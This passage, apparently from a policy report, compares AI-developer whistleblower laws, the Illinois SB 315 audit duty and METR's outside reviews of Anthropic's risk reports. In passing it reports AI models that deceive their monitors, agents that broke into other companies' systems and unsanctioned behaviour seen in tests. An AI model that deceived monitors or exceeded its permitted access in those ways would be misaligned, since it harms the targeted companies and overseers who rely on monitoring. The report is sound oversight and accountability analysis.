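| How serious the danger must be | Catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Catastrophic risk under SB 315; substantial and specific danger under the general act |
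| Who outside the company can receive the report | Attorney General or a federal authority | Any public body, usually after the employee has tried to tell the employer | Emergency agency, Attorney General or a federal authority; any government agency under the general act |
| Anonymous internal channel at large developers | Yes | No | Yes, from 2027 |

The New York salesperson who saw the hacking result would therefore have a good claim to protection. So would a New York engineer who thought a model might kill one person, whereas LawAI reads California's threshold as excluding a risk of 49 deaths. The difference matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California's labor law generally governs the people who work there.

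### Agreements that keep staff quiet

Confidentiality agreements can deter employees from reporting even when the law protects them. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because it had required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards in their severance agreements. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

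The rule helps only if the finding relates to investors. An engineer who knows that a company lied in its S-1 about monitoring can go to the SEC whatever the employment contract says, but one who knows only that a model can help make a nerve agent may have no securities violation to report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

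OpenAI's agreements with staff became the industry's best-known test of the SEC rule. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate the agreements. According to the complaint, they required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case. If the agreements said what the complaint alleges, they would be hard to defend under the rule, which applies even if a company never enforces the terms.

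The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Representatives Obernolte and Lieu introduced a House version. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not the company had broken a law. The protection would cover reports to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, and no employment contract could waive it. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

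### The Illinois audit

Unlike an employee, who has to take a personal risk to report something, an auditor is paid to look. From January 1, 2028, SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to meet this requirement.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

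Under the act, the audit covers only compliance with Section 10, which contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company wrongly decided that it had nothing to report. The auditor may still come across such a case, because Section 10 requires a company to follow its framework, and the framework must cover how the company identifies incidents.

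The auditor's report must explain whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The act does not clearly entitle the two offices to the full version. However, the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because one clause exempts those "in the possession of" either office from public records requests.

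The larger limitation is that the audit checks only whether a company follows its own published framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the requirement relatively modest because it does not evaluate the model or the adequacy of its safeguards. A company could therefore pass the audit with a very dangerous model. If the company promises in its framework to restrict any model that deceives its monitors in more than 1% of tests, an auditor can check whether it ran the tests and what it did about the results. But if the company says only that it "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has nothing to check.

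The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor more to check. An auditor who compares a transparency report with the raw results could discover that the company left out a failed deception test, even if the framework doesn't mention that test. This comparison is probably the audit's best chance of revealing a hidden finding.

Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit requirement as premature, because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The NYU center finds the objection weak, since the law gives the industry until 2028 and creates the demand auditors need to set up. The objection is weak against checking whether a company did what it promised, which ordinary auditors do in other industries. It would be stronger against a law that required auditors to certify models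 as safe. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators dropped it after heavy involvement by the industry.

The framework and audit duties start on the same day, so an auditor hired that January would have almost no record to examine, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The public may therefore not see the first reports until late 2028 or 2029.

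### What METR saw at Anthropic

Until then, outside reviews depend on the developer's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The three reviewers work at METR, the evaluation nonprofit. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

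The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability will offer less reassurance as the models improve.

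The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned this only because METR was allowed to publish, and still doesn't know what the examples were.

METR got more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

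### Who sets the terms

The two Anthropic reviews and the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack gave the companies different kinds of control.

| | Anthropic, October review | Anthropic, November review | OpenAI, August investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | A private report and extensive other data | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | Risk from AI-run research | The agents' behavior on July 7–13 |
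| Notable limit | No evidence beyond the report | Anthropic could redact non-public information | No assessment of OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation |
| Company's power over publication | Veto and redaction; it used neither | Redaction, which METR could reveal | Redaction, which the investigators marked |

OpenAI's limits on subject matter protected it more than Anthropic's unused veto protected Anthropic, because they kept investigators from examining whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. Anthropic's October terms were worse as written, since a veto can suppress a whole review and leave no trace. METR later gained the right to disclose that a company has made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. This is an easy improvement because readers at least know that something is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),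 a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement.

A company can discover a problem while preparing to give an outsider access. Anthropic found the fourth of its real-world break-ins, which its own search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Evaluators also sometimes find incidents themselves. The UK AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behavior by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's tests, and Anthropic then said it would also assess the transcripts from those tests.

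The three state laws give no evaluator a right of access to a developer, except the auditor under the Illinois law. SB 53 also does not protect evaluation firms from retaliation, as LawAI notes, so a developer that dislikes a firm's review can refuse to let it do another. A few organizations do much of this work, and losing access to one large developer would hurt them considerably.

### Measuring how much developers disclose

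Researchers can also compare what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also revised the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

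The index appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it gives a baseline for judging whether the law makes the largest developers more open. But it is a poor guide to hidden dangers. Many of the points concern things like training data and computing power, and IBM's high score is little help in judging the developers whose models have broken into other companies. The researchers can also score only what they can see, so a developer could earn the points for publishing its safety tests while leaving out the worst result.
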